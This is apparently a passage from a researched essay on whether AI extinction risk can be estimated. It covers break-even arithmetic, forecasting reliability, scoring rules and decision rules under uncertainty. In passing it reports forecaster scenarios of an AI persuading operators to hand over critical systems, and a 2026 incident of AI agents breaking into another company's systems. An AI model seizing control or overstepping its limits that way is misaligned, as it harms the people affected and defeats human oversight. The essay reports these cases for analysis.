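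Individual estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01 per cent, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for Roman Yampolskiy, with Yoshua Bengio at 20 per cent, though the list mixes extinction with other disasters. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times. Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent over the same period "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Kauk also put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10 per cent. This adds little evidence, since the models were probably trained on published surveys, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned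 surveys, experts or forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026 asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period, an outcome more specific than disempowerment but broader than extinction. Their median estimate for the period up to 2100 was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and 10 per cent if AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Killing nearly everyone within five years would also count as such a catastrophe, so nobody can consistently give that kind of extinction a higher probability. The experts would therefore probably put extinction below these figures, possibly far below.

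Another set of high probability estimates has little to do with extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030, but it counts a financial loss of over $100 billion as catastrophic even if nobody dies.

### The break-even probability

How low the probability has to be depends on what else the money could do. For the two-programme fund, the answer takes one line of arithmetic. If p is the probability of extinction, the lives that Programme B saves in expectation are:

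p × 1/10,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 × p

This equals the 100 lives saved by Programme A when p is 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 per cent. The table below gives the result for several probabilities, and also for research that removes only one millionth of the risk.

| Probability of extinction | Lives saved if B removes 1/10,000 of the risk | Lives saved if B removes 1/1,000,000 of the risk |
|---|---|---|
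| One in a million | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 per cent (LeCun puts it below this) | Up to 80 | Up to 0.8 |
| 0.38 per cent (superforecasters, 2022) | 3,040 | 30 |
| 3 per cent (AI experts, 2022) | 24,000 | 240 |
| 10 per cent (Hinton, 2026, for the next decade) | 80,000 | 800 |

In the middle column, the audits come out ahead only at the two lowest probabilities. Someone who sided with the cautious superforecasters against the AI experts would still have to choose Programme B, which would save 30 times as many lives. Putting present harms first on this ground therefore requires a probability far below the superforecasters' median.

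The right-hand column shows how much the break-even probability depends on the share of the risk that the research removes. If the share is one millionth, the break-even probability rises to 1 in 80. The superforecasters' figure falls below that, so the audits come out ahead. The share is as disputed as the risk, and nobody can observe an extinction that a research grant prevented. The research might achieve nothing, or even add to the danger by helping companies build more capable systems sooner. Richards and colleagues come close to this objection when they write that predicting how a superintelligence might manipulate people offers no concrete way to prevent it. A person who accepts a 10 per cent risk could therefore still choose the audits because the research does too little, and the size of the risk would no longer matter much.

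The same arithmetic shows how strong Thorstad's objections would have to be to change the fund's decision. Carlsmith treats each of his claims as conditional on the ones before it, so multiplying their probabilities gives the probability that all of them are true. Suppose, for illustration, that a sceptic gives five of the claims one chance in two and the claim about power-seeking one in 100. The result is 1 in 3,200, which is above the break-even point if every such catastrophe means extinction. If the sceptic also gives one chance in 100 to the claim that aligned systems are much harder to build, the result falls to 1 in 160,000, well below the break-even point. Mild doubt about instrumental convergence would therefore not change the decision, but strong doubt about both of the claims that rest on it would. The sceptic would still have to add the risk from misuse and accidents.

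The break-even probability also depends on whose lives count. Adding 80 billion people who might live later to the eight billion alive today would lower it to 1 in 88,000. But most people who would die in an extinction in 2095 have not been born yet, so a fund that counted only people alive today should give a distant extinction less weight than the example does.

### Price's low bar

The break-even calculation is about where to spend money. Price asks when anyone may safely ignore a risk altogether, and he calls his rule "big bang, low bar".

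His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rocket seals warned that the seals could fail in freezing weather. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and the launch went ahead. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, but when the physicist Richard Feynman asked its engineers afterwards, they put the risk at about one in 100. If AI does threaten extinction, eight billion lives are at stake rather than seven.

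Price also argues that the two sides of the debate should not have to meet the same standard of proof. Hospitals accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so dangerous. Criminal courts instead let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing extinction risk could lead to everyone's death, so he thinks anyone who wants to set it aside, even an AI expert, must meet an exceptionally high standard. He criticises the journal *Nature* for calling such concerns "fearmongering" in a 2023 editorial without the expertise to be so sure. Bengio and his co-authors make a similar point in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), writing that an unlikely event can be just as worrying as a likely one if its consequences are bad enough.

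Thorstad puts the burden of proof on the other side, arguing that governments and donors have given AI an unprecedented amount of concern and should have a correspondingly strong argument for it. He and Price are partly concerned with different decisions. A weak argument may be enough to justify continuing to study a risk, while a new law or a large budget needs a stronger one. False alarms also do harm if the trade-off premise holds. In the fund's case, 100 patients die whenever it chooses Programme B, and Price's comparison with a hospital's caution leaves out this kind of harm.

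Price's threshold of one in ten million is also rough. An accident rate per commercial flight is hard to compare with a single probability for a whole century, and passengers accept the risk of flying because they want to get somewhere. Companies and governments might likewise accept some extra danger from AI in return for better medicine, although not everyone exposed to the danger would have agreed to it.

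### How far to trust a low estimate

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a very low estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. One of their cases is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. When scientists calculate that such a disaster has, say, one chance in a billion, that figure assumes that their theory, model and arithmetic are all correct. To find the overall probability of the disaster, X, someone also has to allow for the chance that the argument, A, is flawed:

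P(X) = P(X if A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X if A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

When the argument gives a tiny probability, the second half of the sum, which covers the case where the argument is wrong, can be far larger than the first. Petra, the fund official who votes on probabilities, has an argument that puts extinction at one in five million. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that it is sound, and would otherwise accept the AI experts' 3 per cent. The overall probability is then about 1 in 3,300, some 1,500 times her original figure. Programme B saves about 240 lives in expectation, so by her own rule she should switch to it. To keep voting for the audits, she would have to be about 99.6 per cent sure of her argument, which is a lot of confidence to have in reasoning about machines that do not exist yet. Her vote also depends on which estimate she would accept if her argument were wrong.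 If she would accept the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, Programme B saves only about 30 lives and she can stay with the audits.

Doubt affects high estimates much less. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, and comes to think there is an even chance that the argument for it is worthless, still has an estimate of at least 5 per cent. An extremely low probability is therefore hard to defend with a single argument, however good. Several independent arguments would help, since the estimate would be undermined only if they all failed. Thorstad's objections and the checkpoints are fairly independent, because the objections concern what AI systems would want and the checkpoints concern what they could do. But neither rules out extinction through deliberate misuse.

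### When a probability is small enough to ignore

A critic can reply that this reasoning goes too far, because almost any alarming claim has some small chance of being true. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something far more valuable. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger then raises the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, even if the chance that he is honest is minute. Anyone who always follows expected value therefore seems open to exploitation by whoever makes the most extravagant claim.

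Richards and colleagues make a related objection by comparing concern about extinction with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction is infinitely bad, they write, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else. They point out that societies do not set priorities this way. Governments spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes, for example, because strikes are unlikely and other problems are more pressing.

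The objection is strong when extinction is treated as an infinite or practically unlimited loss, but the fund treats the loss as finite. If eight billion lives are at stake, the audits have a higher expected value than work on a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, so maximizing expected value can mean ignoring a small chance of extinction. But if the fund counts everyone who might ever live, and there could be ten million billion future people, the break-even probability falls to one in ten billion. Almost no argument could establish that the risk is lower than that. The appeal to asteroids is weaker, since a society's habits do not show that its priorities are right, just as following their usual practice did not make NASA's managers right to approve the Challenger launch.

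Price accepts that the mugging is a fair objection to his principle in general, but thinks it irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". The surveys support him on the size of the claimed probabilities. But a sceptic who has reasons to think the researchers are badly mistaken will not be persuaded by their answers, and still faces the question of how certain those reasons can be.

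Some thinkers would solve the mugging by treating any probability below a certain threshold as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, arguing that a healthy man of 56 ignores roughly that chance of dying within the next day. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton set his threshold at about one in two quadrillion, 200 billion times lower. Most people who have studied extinction risk put it above both thresholds.

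The result changes if the threshold applies to the probability that a decision makes a difference. Even if extinction has a probability of 20 per cent, the chance that Programme B prevents it is only 1 in 50,000, so by Buffon's standard the fund should ignore it. Research that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk could pass this test only if extinction were certain. Petra would then vote for the audits whatever the estimate of extinction risk, so the low probability of extinction would no longer be her reason.

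Applied in this way, a threshold also rules out efforts that succeed only through many small contributions. If 10,000 funds could each remove a different ten-thousandth of the risk, together they would remove all of it, but each would conclude that its own share was too small to matter. Thresholds for the risk itself have a similar weakness, because whether the risk falls below the threshold depends on the period chosen. A risk of 1 per cent over a century is about one in 3.7 million on any given day, so a government that applied Buffon's rule every day would never act.

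## The claim that the risk cannot be estimated

The break-even calculation for the two-programme fund helps only someone who has a probability of extinction to compare with it. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists from Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024) that no one has a usable one. If they announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, people would ask for evidence before taking the figure seriously. They think people often forget to ask when the subject is AI. Most published probabilities, such as those behind an insurance premium, come from a tested method, so people tend to trust a guess that looks similar. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask how a forecaster could justify a figure to a sceptic, and they find only three possibilities: past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's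 own judgement.

### Past cases, theory and judgement

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing by counting crashes among similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city. These drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. No reference class is perfect, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difficulty is a matter of degree. Two reasonable classes of drivers might give risks that differ by 20 per cent, which is close enough for insurance. Political events are harder to forecast. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, so anyone forecasting a Greek exit had to choose whether to compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and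 Kapoor object that these cases give no information about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

Even thousands of relevant cases may not be enough to estimate an extinction risk reliably. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, uses terrorism as an example. Researchers listed more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found a regular curve linking the number of deaths to how often attacks that deadly occur. Extending the curve to the whole of humanity gives a three-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the recorded attacks cover about a thousandfold range of deaths, and the extension covers a further ten-millionfold range. If the curve bends down slightly, the estimate is at least a thousand times too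 high.

A theory can make up for missing cases when the process is purely physical. Scientists can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth, and data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how governments respond, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a system as capable as a person would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the system.

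That leaves judgement, and forecasters disagree enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that in the 2022 tournament the top quarter of the AI experts' estimates were at least 100 times higher than the bottom quarter of the superforecasters'. The forecasters' written reasons included scenarios in which an AI persuades operators to hand over critical systems, or accidentally wipes out humanity while cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but think it gives the forecasters' hunches no more authority than anyone else's.

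*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two sides argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12 per cent.

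The form of the question can matter even more. When the institute surveyed college graduates, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was 2 per cent. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for an estimate in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by a factor of several hundred. titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency of people who are unsure to give estimates close to a number they have just seen. The respondents were not specialists, so experts' estimates may depend less on the form of the question.

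### What a track record can show

People often trust a forecaster with a good track record without asking how they reached their forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this does not work for extinction. Skill at one kind of question need not carry over to another, so someone who is excellent at calling elections would not convince anyone that aliens were about to land. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction afterwards, either. Their most technical objection is that a forecaster can greatly exaggerate the probability of rare events without the error showing in their track record.

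Forecasters are usually scored with the logarithmic score or the Brier score. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect score is zero and worse forecasts have more negative scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1 per cent chance and another gives it one in a million.

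| Forecast | Logarithmic score if the event does not happen | Logarithmic score if it happens | Brier score if it does not happen | Brier score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | −0.01 | −4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| One in a million | −0.000001 | −13.8 | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 |

If the true chance of an event is one in a million, the event will almost certainly not happen. A forecaster who said 1 per cent would then lose only a hundredth of a point under the logarithmic score and a ten-thousandth under the Brier score, despite overestimating the chance by a factor of 10,000.

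Narayanan and Kapoor turn this into a thought experiment with two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1 per cent for any event less likely than that. F is therefore the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95 per cent chance of getting the better score.

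Call the floor e, so that here e is 0.01. F and G behave differently only for events whose true probability is below e, and these make up a share e of all events. On those events F's advantage averages about e/4 points under the logarithmic score and e²/3 under the Brier score. Spread over all events, the advantage becomes:

Logarithmic score: e × e/4 = e²/4, or 0.000025 points per forecast

Brier score: e × e²/3 = e³/3, or about 0.0000003 points per forecast

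Luck easily hides an advantage this small. When an event has a true probability of 70 per cent, even a perfect forecaster scores −0.36 if it happens and −1.20 if it does not. Such swings average out slowly, because the uncertainty in an average falls only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. The number of forecasts, N, therefore has to grow with one divided by the square of the advantage:

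Logarithmic score: N is of the order of 1/e⁴, or 100 million

Brier score: N is of the order of 1/e⁶, or one trillion

The Brier figure is larger because squaring a small error makes it even smaller. Both figures are rough orders of magnitude, and a fuller calculation gives about two billion and two trillion.

These totals depend heavily on the assumption that F and G forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, luck would affect them equally in the 99 cases out of 100 where they agreed, and would cancel out of the comparison. About 100,000 forecasts would then be enough under either score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1 per cent. Earthquake researchers face a similar problem. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) calculates how often a score could separate rival models across 2,000 to 20,000 bins, each with a probability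 of one in 1,000, and recommends this kind of check before looking at the observations.

The smaller totals do not solve the problem for forecasts of extinction. The fund's decision depends on whether the risk is above or below 1 in 8,000. Detecting a forecaster who never went below that figure would take more than 80,000 shared forecasts, all about events rarer than 1 in 8,000. These events would also have to be similar enough to extinction by AI for skill at forecasting them to carry over, and finding similar events was the original difficulty.

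Statisticians have found a related limit for forecasts of quantities. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) describes a proof that no proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, can reliably distinguish between forecasts that differ in how they treat extreme values. Using several rules at once might overcome this limit.

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used, avoids the wait until 2100 by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In tests on questions such as the effect of Covid-19 policies, it worked as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it works only if effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and they doubt that it does when there is so little evidence to study. Now that the tournament's medians are public, future participants could also do well by staying close to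 them.

### Reasons to expect inflated estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and they can then reasonably fear that the change will be bad. In the AI safety community, they write, a high estimate has become a way to show commitment. The hobby forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, so it may attract people who already worry about extinction. A few election results would expose a bias shared by election forecasters, but there are no comparable results to check extinction forecasts against.

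They add that the logarithmic score pushes estimates up. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, whereas exaggerating the probability of a rare event adds almost no penalty. They conclude that a forecaster with only a vague range should report the higher end of it.

This goes slightly too far. The score rewards reporting the average of the range, as they explain in a footnote. For someone torn evenly between 1 per cent and one in a million, the average is about 1 in 200, which is near the top of the range but is also the correct figure for calculating expected value. If Petra, the official who votes on probabilities, held those two views with equal confidence, she should use 1 in 200.

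In Kauk's survey of language models, the estimates agreed without independent evidence behind them. The middle 90 per cent ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, while the AI researchers' answers varied five times as much. Kauk thinks the models may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

Other errors could make estimates too high or too low. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and modestly gives Yellowstone a 5 per cent chance of a giant eruption within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. By contrast, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump only a 2 per cent chance in 2015 of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming that he had to survive six stages with an even chance at each. The stages were probably not independent, since a candidate who did well at one was likely to do well at the next. Anyone who multiplies the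 probabilities of several claims to get a low probability of extinction could make the same mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they don't pursue the reasons why. They argue that people are using high estimates to justify laws that restrict freedom, so those people have to defend their numbers. That is a sensible way to assign the burden of proof for proposed restrictions. It fits the two-programme fund less well, because neither audits nor research would restrict anyone, and the fund could be wrong to choose either.

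### Defences of putting a number on it

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events. They say they largely agree with the best-known defence of the practice, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten. Alexander starts from the point that everyone already makes such judgements in words. An expert might call a Mars landing before 2050 unlikely, but some space agencies would act differently if she meant 5 per cent than if she meant 25 per cent, so it helps them if she gives a number.

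He also argues that the numbers can be good even without a formula behind them. Samotsvety, a team that wins forecasting contests, might give an American president a 17 per cent chance of impeachment. Events it gives a 17 per cent chance happen about 17 per cent of the time, and an oil trader who relied on its figures would do better over the years than one who guessed. Alexander accepts that people should be less confident in their estimates about AI. But he argues that someone who knew nothing would have to say 50 per cent, and that most people find this absurd because they do know something, such as that technologies rarely destroy the world.

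The argument about words is the more persuasive of the two for extinction. Samotsvety earned its reputation on questions whose answers later became known. In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* noted that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how much this success declines on other kinds. Numbers don't always prevent misunderstanding either. Narayanan and Kapoor say Lina Khan baffled experts when, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15 per cent.

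Alexander points out that 50 per cent is the right probability of heads both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction, although a person knows far more about the fair one. He thinks anyone who cares about the difference can ask how much evidence lies behind a number. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers have to care, and cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on why two identical estimates can call for different policies. They argue that estimates of extinction risk are based on weak evidence and that the range of reasonable opinion about them is too wide.

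Supporters of forecasting in government reply that nuclear war has no clear reference class either, with one wartime use and a few close calls, yet officials still have to think about what would make it more likely. Changes in a forecast can also be informative. In December 2021 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34 per cent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure was 45 per cent by late January and rose to 70 per cent on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. During the same weeks, some newspapers predicted that Russia would not invade.

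People who give numerical estimates also have to keep them consistent. Suppose someone gives extinction by AI one chance in a million, and gives one chance in 100 to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, he could raise his estimate of extinction to at most 1 in 10,000 without contradicting his earlier estimates. Someone who says only that the risk is "negligible" has not committed to any such limit. However, consistent estimates can still be wrong, and an estimate of extinction risk can't be checked within weeks, as the Ukraine forecast was.

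Forecasts of smaller disasters could provide some answers sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) introduced a dashboard on which AI models forecast various harms from AI. According to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), these range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. Harford thinks the smaller losses might be informative about the larger risks. The models put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050. Experts gave 0.3 and 2 per cent for a catastrophe by the same dates. Forecasts of smaller losses make part of the problem testable, but going from a thousand deaths to extinction still requires extrapolating beyond the evidence, much as titotal did with the curve for terrorism.

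Narayanan and Kapoor concede that better forecasts could answer their objection. But in 2026 they republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface in which they called the new estimates "no more rigorous" than the old. They also wrote that they were not accusing forecasters of trying to mislead, and that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI.

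### Why underestimated progress is a different matter

That panel was recently wrong in the opposite direction from what Narayanan and Kapoor suspect. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that the jump was smaller than it sounds, because there were only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 had solved five.

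Other forecasts had the same fault. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and its experts 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

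It is tempting to conclude that the same people must have underestimated extinction. But a score on a test is a different quantity. Extinction by AI requires very capable systems to exist, and then requires those systems to lead to the death of nearly everyone:

P(extinction) = P(very capable AI) × P(extinction if very capable AI exists)

Progress on benchmarks is evidence mainly about the first probability. Someone who used to give very capable AI an even chance of arriving this century, and now thinks it certain, would double their estimate of extinction risk if they changed nothing else. A hundredfold disagreement must come mostly from the second probability, and a programming test is little help in estimating that. Rapid progress could still affect the second probability indirectly, by leaving less time to prepare. In the 2026 survey described earlier, experts gave a higher chance of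 catastrophe if AI advanced quickly.

The tournament provides a direct test of whether accuracy on short-term questions shows whose extinction estimates to trust. So far 38 of its 172 questions have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were also about equally accurate. These findings weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's fallback position in the 2024 essay, that anyone who did use the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. The 38 questions also covered subjects such as renewable energy and bioweapons, and more answers will come in 2030.

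The panel's mistake also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor recommend forecasting milestones as a better use of forecasters' time. The experts gave a figure, the result arrived quickly, and everyone could see the error. A forecast of extinction by 2100 cannot be corrected in this way.

### Four meanings of "cannot be estimated"

Emil, the official who gives Programme B no weight, relies on the premise that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction. That could mean that no number exists, that none is reliable, that none can be justified to the public, or that there is no evidence at all. People on both sides switch between these claims without noticing, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports only some of them.

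It does not support the claim that no number exists. Anyone can say how confident they are, and hundreds of people have. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Alexander that such numbers exist, since otherwise they would have had no reason to examine how good the numbers were.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest as a case that the estimates are unreliable. There are no similar past cases or theory to base them on, some estimates differ a hundredfold, and forecasts of rare events are hard to score. Even with the two-forecaster calculation corrected, there is no practical way to test a forecaster at the level of precision the fund needs. But unreliable estimates can still differ in plausibility. Narayanan and Kapoor do not treat 0.001 per cent and 90 per cent as equally good guesses, and they thought some groups' estimates deserved more trust than others'.

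The claim about justification also needs a moral premise. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden particular companies and users because of a risk that the government could not demonstrate to them. The premise has less force when a government pays for research, which restricts nobody, although taxpayers could still ask for reasons. It hardly applies to a private charity. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so a charity running the two-programme fund could consult forecasts.

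There can be evidence about the risk even if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past breakthroughs and disasters offer insights that can't be turned into numbers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists questions that researchers can pursue without a precise probability, including which assumptions matter most and what evidence would change the assessment. For example, AI agents broke into another company's systems in 2026. The incident is evidence about whether systems will overstep their limits while pursuing a goal, even though nobody can say by how many percentage points it should raise an estimate of extinction risk.

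Emil's conclusion would be easiest to defend if there were no evidence about the risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor establish only that the available numbers are unreliable. He needs a further argument to conclude from this that the risk deserves no weight. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader of the essay asked how they could know this if forecasts of the risk are so poor. They could answer that it is sometimes easier to tell whether a policy raises or lowers a risk than to say how large the risk is, but supporters of restrictions could give the same answer.

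## How to decide when a risk cannot be estimated

Emil, the fund official who votes on epistemic grounds, thinks nobody can estimate the probability that AI will cause extinction, so he gives the research programme no weight. Narayanan and Kapoor provide good reasons to distrust the published figures. But to justify his vote, Emil also needs a rule that a harm deserves no weight if nobody can estimate its probability. People who have to decide without probabilities have proposed several other rules, and some of them favour the research.

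### Risk, uncertainty and ranges of probability

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk and uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases where people can work out the probabilities, as with dice, or count past cases, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unlike any other for anyone to measure the odds, such as starting an unusual business. In Knight's terms, Narayanan and Kapoor are saying that extinction by AI is an uncertainty, although nearly everyone calls it a risk. Knight thought business owners earned their profits by acting on their own judgement under uncertainty, and he did not conclude that people should ignore what they cannot measure.

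In a well-known example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. A player wins $100 by drawing a ball of a named colour. Many people prefer to bet on the urn with known proportions, whichever colour wins. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

Emil's rule is much stricter than ambiguity aversion. Nobody can estimate the chance of drawing black or red from the unknown urn, so he would pay nothing for a bet on either colour, even though the two bets together are certain to pay $100. His treatment of extinction has the same problem. He gives it no weight and gives survival full weight, although he claims to know the probability of neither. He could reply that survival is the normal course of events and that anyone who predicts otherwise has to show why. That is reasonable, but it amounts to judging that extinction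 is unlikely, which is Petra's argument.

Another way to represent this kind of ignorance is an imprecise probability, a range used when the evidence does not support a single number. Suppose the fund puts the probability of extinction between one in a million and 3 per cent, the AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament. Programme B, the research, would save between 0.8 and 24,000 lives in expectation, while Programme A, the audits, would save 100 for certain. The break-even probability of 1 in 8,000 lies inside this range, so Petra's method of choosing the higher expected value no longer gives an answer.

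### Four rules for the same choice

The fund still has to spend its money. The table applies four rules to the choice, using expected lives and deaths throughout.

| Rule | Programme A (audits) | Programme B (research) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight: ignore benefits that depend on a probability nobody can estimate | 100 lives saved | 0 lives saved | A |
| Least good: compare the fewest lives each programme might save | 100 | 0.8 | A |
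| Worst loss: compare the most deaths that might remain under each programme | 240,000,000 | 239,976,100 | B |
| Least regret: compare the most lives the fund might lose by choosing wrongly | 23,900 | 99.2 | B |

The worst-loss figures come from the top of the range. A 3 per cent chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 240 million. Programme B lowers this by 24,000 but leaves the 100 patients to die, so the total falls by 23,900.

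Regret is the gap between what the fund achieves and what it could have achieved if it had known the true probability. If the fund chooses the audits and the probability is 3 per cent, it saves 100 lives when it could have saved 24,000. If it chooses the research and the probability is one in a million, it saves 0.8 of a life when it could have saved 100. Choosing the audits could lead to the larger regret, so a fund that wants to limit its regret chooses the research.

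Each of these rules except the no-weight rule compares one point in the range with the break-even probability. The least-good rule uses the bottom of the range, the worst-loss rule uses the top, and the least-regret rule uses the midpoint. A fund that lowered the top of its range to 1 in 5,000 would still choose the research under the worst-loss rule but would switch to the audits under the least-regret rule.

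Emil can object that the ends of the range are as hard to justify as any single estimate. If a fund included every opinion, its most frightened adviser would decide under the worst-loss rule and its most relaxed adviser under the least-good rule. This is a serious problem, but the worst-loss rule needs less information than it seems to. The fund does not have to defend 3 per cent as the top of the range, because any top above 1 in 8,000 gives the same result. It only has to decide whether the evidence rules out probabilities above 1 in 8,000.

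A more damaging objection is that nobody knows whether the research would work. Suppose it might equally add one ten-thousandth to the risk. At 3 per cent, Programme B could then cause 24,000 deaths in expectation, on top of the 100 patients. The worst-loss rule would now favour the audits, and so would the least-regret rule, though only just, because the largest regret would be 24,100 lives from choosing the research and 23,900 from choosing the audits. A fund that took this possibility seriously would choose the audits under all four rules. However, its reason would be doubt about the research, which it could address by looking for a research programme less likely to backfire.

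Not knowing the probability therefore does not settle which programme should come first. Under the original assumptions, two funds that know equally little can make opposite choices because they follow different rules, and Emil has to defend the rule he follows.

### The difference a fund makes and the state of the world

The least-good and worst-loss rules are both pessimistic, but they disagree because a donor can be cautious about different things. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the desire to make a difference* that she may want to avoid the possibility that her own gift achieves nothing, or she may want to avoid terrible outcomes for the world, whoever causes or prevents them.

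Greaves and three co-authors, all philosophers at Oxford when they wrote the paper, describe Evie, who has $1,000 to give away. She believes that reducing extinction risk has the higher expected value, but her gift has only a minute chance of making the difference between extinction and survival. Giving to a global health charity would very probably do a modest amount of good. Many people in her position choose the health charity and say they are being cautious. Greaves and her co-authors reply that this explanation works only if Evie is cautious about the difference she herself makes. Caution about how the world turns out may favour work on extinction, although they note that it can go either way.

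They make a similar point about unknown probabilities. The effects of extinction research are more uncertain than those of a well-tested health programme, so a donor who dislikes uncertainty about her own results will avoid it. But the danger to humanity is already very uncertain, and there is no particular reason to think the research would add to that uncertainty.

One of the models they describe allows for degrees of pessimism. It gives each option a score:

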